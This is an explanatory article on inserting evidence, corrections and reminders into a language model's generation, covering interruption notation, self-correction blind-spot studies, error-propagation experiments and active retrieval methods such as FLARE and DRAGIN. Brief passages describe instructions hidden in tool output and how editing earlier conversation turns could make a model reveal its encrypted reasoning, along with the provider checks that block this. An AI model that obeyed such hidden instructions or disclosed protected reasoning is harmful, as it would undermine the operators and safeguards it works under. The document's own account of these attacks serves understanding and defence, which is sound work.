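# Inserting Evidence, Reminders and Corrections While a Language Model Is Generating

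## What does it mean to insert text into a generation under way?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. Inserting text into a generation under way means pausing the program partway through an answer, adding words it did not write, and letting it continue from the longer text. The added words might be a document from a search engine, a report that a calculation does not balance, a change of plan from the user, or a repeat of instructions from an hour ago. Developers do this because an early mistake becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything after it. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer observe in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) that a single wrong step tends to propagate. The model then continues working from a false premise.

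### How a model writes

A language model generates text one *token* at a time. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The *prefix* is all the text the model conditions on when it produces the next token, including what it has already written.

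The software stores intermediate results from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, but those results are also determined by the prefix, so the same prefix gives the same probabilities. The model therefore processes an inserted sentence the same way as one it generated, with no separate record of who wrote which token.

In a chat, the prefix is one long text in which special tokens mark off stretches with different *roles*. The system role carries standing instructions from whoever runs the application, the user role the person's messages, the assistant role the model's replies, and the tool role the output of programs that the model has called. Formats differ in detail. In Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for software that calls the company's Claude models, a tool result goes inside a user message. In one example, the model requests the price of a stock index, the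 application looks it up and returns "259.75 USD", and the model continues. The same page describes *prefill*, a limiting case of insertion in which the developer writes the opening words of the assistant's reply. After a multiple-choice question, for example, the developer might supply "The best answer is (" and the model would continue from the open bracket.

Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, the working that precedes the final answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* uses gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, to show that the trace is ordinary text. One marker opens a channel named "analysis", the model writes its working there in plain words, and a later marker opens the channel for the final answer. The post also describes software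 for DeepSeek's models that switches reasoning off by inserting the end-of-trace marker before the model starts a trace.

A reply can also pause for tool calls. Anthropic's *Thinking* treats the whole loop of calls and results as a single assistant turn, since the model resumes the same response after each result. A search result can therefore appear in the middle of the model's turn, even though the format assigns it the user role.

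### Notation for an interrupted generation

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, supply a compact notation. Let $M$ be the model, $q$ the question, $r = (r_1, \dots, r_T)$ the reasoning trace and $a$ the answer. Left alone, the model maps the question to a trace and an answer, $M(q) \mapsto (r, a)$. An interruption splits this into two stages:

$$M(q) \mapsto r_{:X}, \qquad M(q, r_{:X}, i) \mapsto (r'_{X:}, a')$$

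Here $X$ is a fraction of the full trace, so $r_{:X}$ holds its first $\lfloor XT \rfloor$ tokens, and $i$ is the insertion. The model receives the question, its own partial trace and the insertion, then produces the rest of the trace and an answer. Primes mark these two outputs because both may differ from what the model would have written without the interruption. Wu and colleagues measure accuracy as $A_i(X) = \Pr[a' = a^* \mid X, i]$, the chance that the new answer matches the correct answer $a^*$, and computation as $L_i(X)$, the number of tokens generated after the interruption.

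Suppose the question is 12 − (5 − 3) + 4, for which the correct answer is 14. The model's trace begins:

```
12 − (5 − 3) + 4
= 12 − 5 − 3 + 4
= 7 − 3 + 4
```

The second line has a sign error, since opening the bracket should give + 3. The third line follows correctly from the second, and the trace is heading for an answer of 8. If the full trace would have had four lines of equal length, stopping after the second line gives $X = 0.5$.

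A correction to this trace doesn't change the right answer, $a^*$, but an update does. If the user writes in that the 12 should have been a 20, the right answer becomes 22, and a model that ignores the message will be wrong even if it adds correctly. Wu and colleagues build their tests on updates for which $a^*(q) \neq a^*(q, u)$, where $u$ is the update.

### The four choices

Every method of insertion determines when to interrupt generation, what text to insert, where to put it, and what to do with the text already generated.

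In the system of Elimelech and colleagues, a failed check triggers the insertion. Software picks out each equation as the model completes it and evaluates both sides. Only a clear failure stops the model, so equations that the software cannot evaluate in time, or at all, go through. In the sum, the two sides of the first equation come to 14 and 8, so the check fails on the second line. The model will be a little way into the third line by then, because it continues to write while the check runs.

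Other rules would insert text at different points in the same trace. If the rule inserts text every three lines, the prefix already includes 7 − 3 + 4. If a user reads only the result before stepping in, the prefix includes the 8. A rule triggered by low token confidence inserts text at the minus sign if the model gave that sign a low probability, but the model may well have given it a high one, in which case the rule inserts nothing.

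Wu and colleagues cut their traces at set fractions of the full length, from 0.1 to 0.9. This makes for a clean experiment, but nobody could use the rule during live generation because the fraction depends on the length of the finished trace. They had to generate each full trace before cutting it. They repeated the test with cuts at sentence boundaries and at absolute token counts, and found consistent trends.

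Insertions vary in how much information they give the model. The shortest may be a marker that closes the trace and forces an answer, or the word "Wait", which signals a problem without identifying an error. A longer message can locate the error. Elimelech and colleagues append a sentence in the model's own voice that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and then gives the values of the two sides. It doesn't supply the correct derivation or the final answer, so the model has to find the repair. A sum this small is a poor test of that, however, because the value of the left side, 14, is also the answer. An insertion can also state the correct line or add outside material, such as a retrieved passage on how to open brackets.

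Take a message that locates the fault and no more. Before the insertion the prefix, after the question, reads:

```
12 − (5 − 3) + 4
= 12 − 5 − 3 + 4
```

Afterwards it reads:

```
12 − (5 − 3) + 4
= 12 − 5 − 3 + 4
Wait, the sign of the 3 in that line is wrong. Let me redo it.
```

The next token the model writes continues from "redo it", as though the doubt had been its own.

**The place.** The same information could sit elsewhere in the prefix, and the surrounding markers would then attribute it to somebody else.

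| Place | What follows the second line in the prefix |
|---|---|
| The model's own turn | "Wait, the sign of the 3 in that line is wrong. Let me redo it." |
| A user turn | A marker that ends the model's turn, a marker that opens the user's turn, then "The sign of the 3 in your second line is wrong." |
| A tool result | The model's call to a calculator, then the calculator's output: first line 14, second line 8 |

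The last of these is available only if the model has called a tool, because the result has to answer a call.

Developers train models to give text different weight depending on its role. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* ranks system text above user text when the two conflict. It tells developers to leave retrieved documents and other third-party material in tool results, where it doesn't have that authority. Placement can also affect whether an insertion works at all. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist instructions hidden in tool output, and the page warns that they may treat a system message placed directly after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it.

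Wu and colleagues put most of their insertions in the model's own turn, partly because Qwen3, one of the models they tested, supports only a single block of reasoning and often loses the correct format after a new user turn. They wrapped updates in tags and told the model in the system prompt to expect them.

**The faulty text.** Once the insertion is ready, the wrong line can stay, go, or give way to a better one. Keeping everything is the simplest course:

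```
12 − (5 − 3) + 4
= 12 − 5 − 3 + 4
= 7 − 3 + 4
Wait, the sign of the 3 in the second line is wrong. Let me redo it.
```

The alternative is *rollback*, which means discarding text back to an earlier point before generation resumes. In the notation, rollback to a point $Y$ puts the shorter $r_{:Y}$ in place of $r_{:X}$. Elimelech and colleagues roll back partway. They discard whatever the model wrote after the faulty step but keep the step itself, so that the message has something to refer to, and the prefix is then the three-line one shown under content above. A deeper rollback removes the faulty step as well and leaves a single line:

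```
12 − (5 − 3) + 4
```

With nothing added, this is a prefix the model has already been in. If the sampling rule always takes the most probable token, the same wrong sign comes out again; random sampling at least allows a different draw. Replacement avoids the problem by writing the repair into the trace:

```
12 − (5 − 3) + 4
= 12 − 5 + 3 + 4
```

Replacing the line that has the wrong sign leaves no trace of the mistake in the prefix, but somebody other than the model has to know the right line. Keeping the faulty line requires less of the checker, but the wrong sign stays in the context for every later token, and models tend to carry on from errors they have written.

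### Neighbouring techniques

Several familiar techniques change a model's output without intervening in a generation under way, and the notation helps distinguish them. Retrieval before generation adds documents to $q$ before the first token of $r$ exists. It can supply a rule about brackets, but it cannot respond to the wrong sign, because the model has not written it yet.

Revising a finished answer means waiting for the complete $r$ and $a$, then asking for another attempt. Elimelech and colleagues object that by then the model has already generated all the reasoning that follows the faulty step, and that a fresh attempt may repeat much of it. The boundary between revision and insertion is less clear in long sessions with tools. A test result that arrives between two tool calls is an insertion by the definition used here, even if the model asked for it, because the model did not choose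 the result's wording.

An experimenter who changes internal activations alters the numbers that the network computes to produce the next token, but leaves the text of the prefix unchanged.

Retraining changes $M$ for every later question, but as Elimelech and colleagues note, it does not ensure that any particular new response is correct. Retraining can alter *parametric knowledge*, which is the information a model can produce from training alone. An insertion leaves parametric knowledge unchanged and adds to *contextual knowledge*, which is the information in the prefix, such as the contents of a retrieved document.

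### Which models outsiders can interrupt

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, controls the entire prefix and can stop generation at any token to cut or rewrite it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers who host gpt-oss can expose its raw reasoning as a readable field, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer this. DeepSeek's hosted service offers some of the same control over the prefix through *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, which lets a user write the start of the assistant's message and have the model complete it.

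The makers of the leading closed models allow much less. Anthropic never releases Claude's raw reasoning in readable form. It returns a summary or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and developers who send that copy back during tool use may not edit, reorder or partly drop it. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject prefill. OpenAI likewise hides its reasoning tokens and passes reasoning between calls only as opaque items. Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted representations of Gemini's reasoning, which developers should return exactly as received.

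Anthropic has since also restricted changes to the text around the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the service checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. This check applies on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and on several other models for accounts opened from August 31, 2026. If anything differs, the request fails, unless the developer has agreed to let the service drop the reasoning. Anthropic wants to stop rivals from training their own models on Claude's reasoning, and an edit to the earlier conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print it. Legitimate software that inserts reminders into earlier turns may need rewriting.

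Wu and colleagues tested five families of open-weight models but reported that they could not test closed models the same way, because the interfaces did not support interruptions or updates during reasoning. They instead had GPT-5.4-Mini write out its reasoning in labelled fields within the visible answer, but they do not consider this a faithful substitute.

Part of that gap has closed. With the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* lets a user send a message while a response is running. The server finishes the current output item, then starts a continuation that includes the message. It does not rewrite what it has already sent, so the experimenter cannot choose $X$ to the exact token. Anthropic's system messages have a similar limit. In a loop of tool calls, they go after a batch of tool results, never between a call and its result.

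An outsider can thus measure how a leading closed model responds to a user's update or a misleading search result, and can insert a false earlier reply into the conversation history. But an experimenter needs open weights or employee access to put a wrong sign into the second line of a model's private reasoning and see whether the model corrects it in the third.

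## Why does a model carry on from its own mistakes?

Sometimes a model carries on from a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to detect it. Experiments since 2023 have also found cases where a model builds on a false statement in its own text, even though it rejects the same statement when shown it alone. The distinction matters because simply prompting a model to look again can help only if it already has the knowledge to find the mistake.

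### Hallucination snowballing

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number was prime (all were), a third whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college (none had), and a third whether a list of one-way flights connected two cities (none did). These questions need working out, but 98% of ChatGPT's replies and 96% of GPT-4's gave "Yes" or "No" as the first token and explained afterwards. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 83%.

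When ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with a wrong answer, they went on to produce false support for it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its false claims one at a time, in separate sessions without the earlier replies. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. This pattern is called *hallucination snowballing*, where a hallucination is a fluent false statement. The percentages may slightly overstate how well the models recognise their errors, because every factor offered for a prime number was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well.

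Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern in two steps. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does too little computation per token to test a large number for primality before the first word, so the opening "No" is partly a guess. Once "No" is in the prefix, a coherent continuation gives reasons for it. Training does little to prepare a model for this, because the model learns to continue text that people wrote and seldom continues from its own errors. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation *exposure bias*.

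Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, so that the working came before the answer, cut the error rates to 9% and 4%. The remaining errors were of the same kind. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, the working included a claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately. Today's reasoning models write their working first by default, so they avoid the one-word guess, but they can still make a mistake partway through the working.

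Models also imitate patterns in the prefix, including bad ones. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a given type of error was 7 to 200 times more likely to appear in the completion when the existing code already contained it, depending on the type. This is only a correlation, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested the effect directly by planting errors in the record of a model's earlier turns. Planting more errors lowered accuracy at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that failed attempts in the prefix cut performance by 10–20% across 11 models and 8 reasoning tasks, and that the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself removed the effect, which is an argument for rollback.

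### The same error under two roles

Asking about a claim in a new session changes its author, but it also removes the question and the rest of the reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) keeps that context and changes only the role. It uses a *planted error*, a mistake that the experimenter writes into the prefix. The model either continues from the error in its own turn or replies to the identical text in the user's message. Tsui's simplest example asks for 1 + 1 and plants "The answer is 3." The model stopped there when the words were in its own turn, but objected and gave 2 when they were in the user's message.

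A model that corrects the user's error but not its own evidently has the knowledge it needs. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as the share of this ability that disappears when the error moves into the model's turn:

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

The blind spot $B$ is set to zero if a model never corrects the user's error. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that still accepted prefill, reached the right answer on 99.7% of trivial questions when the error was the user's and on 42.7% when it was the model's own. Its blind spot was therefore $1 - 0.427/0.997 = 0.572$, or 57%. Because $B$ is a ratio, it can exaggerate a small difference in accuracy. On harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 18.1% with the user's error and 2.0% with its own, which gives a blind spot of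 89% even though the scores differ by only 16 percentage points.

The main experiment tested 14 open models without reasoning training on three sets of problems. The first had 286 trivial questions. The second had 1,313 word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school mathematics, and GPT-4.1 had written a mistake into each. The third and hardest had 448 problems with real errors made by a language model other than the one under test. The average blind spot was 64.5%, but the models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning switched off, recovered from fewer than 1%.

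Tsui then appended a single word after the error in the model's turn. These are the average accuracies across the 14 models:

| Condition | Trivial questions | GSM8K problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
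| Error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Inserting "Wait" reduced the blind spot rate by 89.3%, to about 7%. Since the word doesn't identify a particular error, the models must already have been able to find and correct their mistakes.

Tsui acknowledges that role and position always change together in this design, so it cannot separate their effects. An error in the user's message comes before a fresh reply, while an error in the model's turn comes in the middle of one. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) left a wrong claim in the model's earlier reasoning and added an identical copy under another role, as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. Under the best of these roles, models named and rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often in the 10 of 12 settings where the difference was statistically significant.

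Each setting had only 30 problems, and the claim appeared once in the baseline but twice in the other conditions, so some of the gain may come from repetition. On one model, Chen and colleagues separately tested the effects of changing the role label and of setting the claim apart. They found that both contributed, but that relabelling did not make final answers more accurate. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so the lack of an objection is weak evidence that a model failed to correct the error.

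### Training on clean answers

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) conjectured that training data contains little or no text in which an error is immediately followed by its correction. Tsui later counted words that can signal a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in eight collections used to train models after their initial training. The median example contained none of these words in the five ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. Some of that difference arises because traces are much longer than ordinary answers, but an ordinary example with no such word gives a model no practice in correcting itself, however long the example is.

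A training experiment supports the conjecture better than the counts do. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (gave it a short course of further training) on 5,306 reasoning traces, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, yet recovery from the model's own errors on GSM8K problems rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The model had apparently learned to correct itself rather than learned new mathematics. The 76% figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the blind spot is calculated by dividing accuracy on the model's own errors by accuracy on the user's errors. The latter fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on the same problems, which shrinks the blind spot even without better recovery from the model's own errors.

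Models trained to reason had a blind spot near zero, and occasionally below zero. The Qwen3 models allow a direct comparison because the same parameters run with reasoning on or off. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of planted errors with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" appended, and 89.4% with reasoning on. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models often reach a correct answer from a trace with a planted error.

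The habit of self-checking can be fragile. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered something in the first 100 tokens of a solution and had a model continue from there. QwQ, an early reasoning model, solved 66% of GSM8K problems when it had written the altered opening itself, but only 24% when another model had. Its self-checking seems to have started only when the preceding text resembled its own writing. DeepSeek's much larger R1 solved 89% and 87% in the same two conditions.

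### Signals inside the network

Tsui also looked for the effect of role in the model's internal activations. Let $h_{\text{own}}$ be the activations at the last token of an error in the model's turn, and $h_{\text{user}}$ those for the same error in the user's. Averaging the difference over $N$ problems gives a direction:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\text{own}}^{(i)} - h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}\right)$$

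Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model processes its own error pushes the activations towards the state that a user's error would produce. On GSM8K problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, about half its rate on the user's errors. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect. In most cases, $d$ also worked on the other problem sets. Tsui tried this on only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along $d$ in either model, so it must work in some other way, perhaps through an association between such words and second thoughts in the original training text.

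Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on models' activations to tell sound reasoning traces from faulty ones. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence barely differed, at 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. The researchers could not use the classifier's signal to repair the errors, but such a classifier might still trigger an insertion.

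*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) also gives a mathematical theory of the blind spot. Its central proof fails because it derives that a word like "Wait" must have an effect below a certain threshold, then concludes that the effect must be above it.

### Errors that the models made themselves

Planted errors have a serious limit as evidence of how a model handles its own mistakes. An experimenter can insert 1 + 1 = 3 into the output of a model that would never have written it, and that model has the knowledge to correct it. The errors a model makes on its own cluster where its knowledge is weak, so it is less likely to be able to correct them.

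Tsui checked this by collecting mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showing each model its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, which corrected 65% of planted GSM8K errors in the user's role, corrected about 10% of its own errors from a separate mathematics collection. That collection includes olympiad problems, but the figure was still only about 12% without the hardest sources. Tsui calls the 4.3% to 10.8% range a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, which is fair, since one failed attempt doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. But the range is far below 64.5%, which measures how much a role can suppress an ability the model has, not the share of everyday mistakes a model could fix if prompted.

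These results seem to conflict with the snowballing study, in which models rejected most of their own false claims. But Zhang and colleagues chose questions for which a model's false justification would be easy to check, and they asked about one claim at a time. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 is much easier than finding the fault in a long solution and then solving the problem. Natural errors include both easily checked claims and faults that are hard to find, in proportions that nobody has measured well.

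### One altered step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked how far the written working determines the answer at all. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, cut everything after it and made the model go on. Suppose the original step adds 3 apples to 5 and gets 8, and the altered step adds 7 and gets 12. They distinguish three outcomes:

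- *Bypass*: the model ignores the alteration and carries on to 8.
- *Self-correction*: it remarks that the problem gives 3 apples, not 7, and returns to 8.
- *Error propagation*: it continues from 12 and gets the wrong answer.

The main model was Gemma-2-9B, with 21,238 continuations from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

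| Collection | Accuracy before alteration | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The propagation rates in the last column are the most reliable. A language model sorted the continuations, and how it separated bypass from self-correction depended heavily on its instructions. Across four versions of the prompt, bypass made up from 4% to 89% of the continuations that ended correctly. The propagation rates did not change, because propagation depends on whether the final answer is wrong. The rate for BIG-Bench Hard still needs correcting, because the software sometimes misread a right answer as wrong. In a small random sample, human readers put propagation there at 24%, compared with the software's 44%. The three collections stay in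 the same order with this correction.

GSM8K is the easiest of the three, but it was also the only one with altered numbers and operators; the others had altered statements, such as a confident assertion of a wrong option. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations, using a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult case. The figures are rates of error propagation:

| Type of alteration | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
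|---|---|---|
| Numbers and operators | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Statements | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Propagation rises with difficulty in both rows. In a regression over 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. These figures seem to overstate the role of difficulty, since the type of error makes a difference of 46 points in the right-hand column. On two other tasks, logic and counting, altered numbers propagated slightly less than altered statements, presumably because the numbers were irrelevant. Better evidence that difficulty matters comes from MMLU, where the question format and the alterations stayed the same across subjects. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, which was easy for the model, to 53.7% in global facts.

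Early alterations did more damage than late ones. Errors a quarter of the way through propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through, partly because the later errors had fewer remaining steps to affect.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern but propagated errors more often throughout, with rates up to 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A model trained on R1's reasoning traces propagated them far less often, at rates between 2.7% and 16.8%, which did not rise consistently with difficulty. Jia and Mu tested only three models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the exact rates are a weak guide to the leading models of 2026.

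The GSM8K figures are also hard to reconcile with other work. Llama-3.1-8B propagated 12.4% of errors in Jia and Mu's test but failed to recover from 98% in Tsui's GSM8K test. Much of the gap probably comes from where the text stops. Tsui's examples continue to a stated wrong answer, while Jia and Mu cut the working off at the altered step and left the model to continue from there. The stopping point can't explain all of it, because Silver and colleagues also stopped early and saw Gemma 2 27B, a larger relative of Jia and Mu's main model, fall from 91% to 12%. Their alterations included misstated facts from the question, such as an overtime rate of 1.5 where the problem gives 1.2, and these may be harder to recover from than a swapped operator.

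### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Tsui's test identifies knowledge that the model has but fails to use, while Jia and Mu's test shows when the model depends on what it has already written. On an easy problem, the model can reach the answer by another route, so a wrong line does little harm and may not need correcting. On a problem near the limit of its ability, the model has little to rely on except what it has written. Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, but one correct answer to a hard multiple-choice question is weak evidence that the model could answer it correctly again after starting from an error.

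Prompting with "Wait" helped two models by very different amounts on Tsui's harder problems. With reasoning off, Qwen3-30B recovered from 19 of every 100 planted errors unaided, 68 after "Wait" and 78 when the error was the user's. It therefore had the knowledge to correct most of the errors it missed unaided. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 2 unaided, 19 after "Wait" and 18 when the error was the user's, so the prompt only brought it up to the level of its knowledge.

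A model can sometimes correct more errors than its score on errors presented as the user's suggests. Llama-3.3-70B did better after "Wait" (46%) than on the user's errors (36%), and DeepSeek-V3's score on the user's errors rose from 78% to 94% when it could write four times as much. Some errors that seem to come from missing knowledge therefore come from too little working, which is a reason to make a model think for longer. But Llama-3.1-8B failed to correct about 80% of the planted errors in either role and after "Wait", and it corrected an even smaller share of its natural errors. To repair such errors, an insertion will usually have to contain something the model could not produce alone, such as a computed value or a retrieved fact.

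## How does a model fetch evidence while it is writing?

Sometimes the right search query only becomes clear once part of the answer is written. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and searching with the question returns a Wikipedia page that doesn't name the country. The model first has to work out that a company called Mack Rides built it, then search for the company. *Active retrieval* means searching for documents during generation, at moments determined by the model or a rule, instead of once at the start.

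### FLARE step by step

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, short for forward-looking active retrieval. The model drafts its next sentence, and the software uses the draft both to decide whether to search and to write the query.

1. *Start.* The software searches with the user's question, and the model drafts its first sentence from the results.
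2. *Draft.* The model drafts each later sentence without any documents.
3. *Test.* If every token in the draft has a probability of at least $\theta$, the sentence stays and the model moves on.
4. *Query.* If any token falls below $\theta$, the software turns the draft into a query. It either drops the tokens with a probability below a second threshold, $\beta$, or has another model write a question to which the doubtful phrase would be the answer.
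5. *Retrieve.* The software places the passages it finds in front of the user's question, replacing any earlier ones.
6. *Rewrite.* The software discards the draft, and the model writes the sentence again.

In symbols, let $x$ be the question, $y_{<t}$ the sentences accepted so far, $\hat{s}_t$ the draft and $D$ the retrieved passages. The next sentence is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_t & \text{if every token of } \hat{s}_t \text{ has probability} \geq \theta \\ \text{LM}([D, x, y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

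The draft $\hat{s}_t$ does not appear in the second line, so the model has no record of it when it rewrites the sentence.

Jiang and colleagues use the example of a model that writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Suppose that the draft had these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Joe | Biden | attended | the | University | of | Pennsylvania |
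|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

With $\theta = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.4$, two tokens fall below $\theta$, so FLARE searches. Only "Pennsylvania" falls below $\beta$, so FLARE removes it and searches for "Joe Biden attended the University of". Leaving the wrong name in could have brought back pages about Biden and Pennsylvania. The search returns a passage that mentions Delaware, and the model rewrites the sentence with the right name.

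The low probability of "attended" shows a weakness of the rule, because the model may only be undecided between "attended", "studied at" and "went to", which are all true. If "Pennsylvania" had a probability of 0.9, "attended" would still trigger a search, but the query would contain the error. If both words were above 0.8, no search would run and the false sentence would stay.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with GPT-3.5 on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, each of which needs two linked facts from Wikipedia. The model answered 28.2% correctly with no retrieval, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. Much of the gain came from using the drafted next sentence as the search query. Searching at every sentence this way scored 48.8%, while using the previous sentence as the query scored 39.0%, no better than a single search. The threshold mainly reduced the number of searches.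 Accuracy stopped rising once FLARE searched for more than 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than 50% of sentences.

In another version, the model wrote its own search commands, following instructions and examples. This version scored only 42.4%, so in 2023 a fixed rule chose searches better than the model did.

### Other triggers and other queries

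IRCoT, the system of Trivedi and colleagues, searches after every sentence of reasoning and uses that sentence as the query. It stops when a sentence contains "answer is" or after eight steps. The model then answers the question in a fresh run, using all the retrieved passages but not the earlier reasoning. With GPT-3, IRCoT scored 7 to 13 points higher than a single search on three of four question sets, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. On the fourth it made no difference, probably because GPT-3 already had the relevant knowledge.

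In **Self-RAG**, the decision to search is part of the model's training. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, added special tokens to the vocabulary and trained a model to write them. One kind signals whether to retrieve. Three others grade the result: whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence, and how useful the response is. When the model writes the retrieval token, it produces one candidate sentence for each passage $d$, and the software ranks the candidates by

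$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + \sum_{G} w^G s^G$$

Here $s^G$ is the normalised probability of the best grade of kind $G$, and $w^G$ is a weight the developer sets. A developer who cares most about accuracy can raise the weight on support, so that a sentence backed by its passage ranks above a more fluent one that isn't.

**DRAGIN** refines FLARE's trigger. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, score each token $t_i$ by

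$$S(t_i) = H_i \cdot a_{\max}(i) \cdot s_i$$

The entropy $H_i$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to a later one, and $a_{\max}(i)$ is the largest weight that any later token gives to token $i$. Uncertainty over "attended" therefore has little effect on the score if no later token gives the word much weight. The last factor, $s_i$, is zero for common words such as "the" and one for the rest. When a score passes the threshold, the software builds a query from the earlier words that received the most attention at that point, cuts the text at the doubtful token and has the model continue with the retrieved passages.

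Su and colleagues compared DRAGIN with FLARE, with a single initial search, and with searches at fixed intervals, using three open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. DRAGIN did better than a single initial search in 10 of 12 comparisons, while FLARE did worse in 11. FLARE's success with GPT-3.5 evidently did not carry over to small open models.

**Search-o1** (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets a model search during a long reasoning trace. Li and colleagues noticed that the reasoning model QwQ wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times on average while working on a difficult science question. They instructed the model to write a query between special markers whenever it lacked a fact, such as the structure of the compound trans-cinnamaldehyde in their example chemistry problem. The software pauses the trace, runs the search, and gives the same model the pages, the query and the reasoning so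 far in a separate generation. There the model condenses the pages, and only the condensed version enters the trace, because Li and colleagues had found that whole documents disrupted the reasoning.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses similar markers but teaches the model when to use them through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An attempt earns 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for searching. The training update skips the retrieved tokens because the model did not write them. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a prompt to reconsider, worded as if the model had written it: "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."

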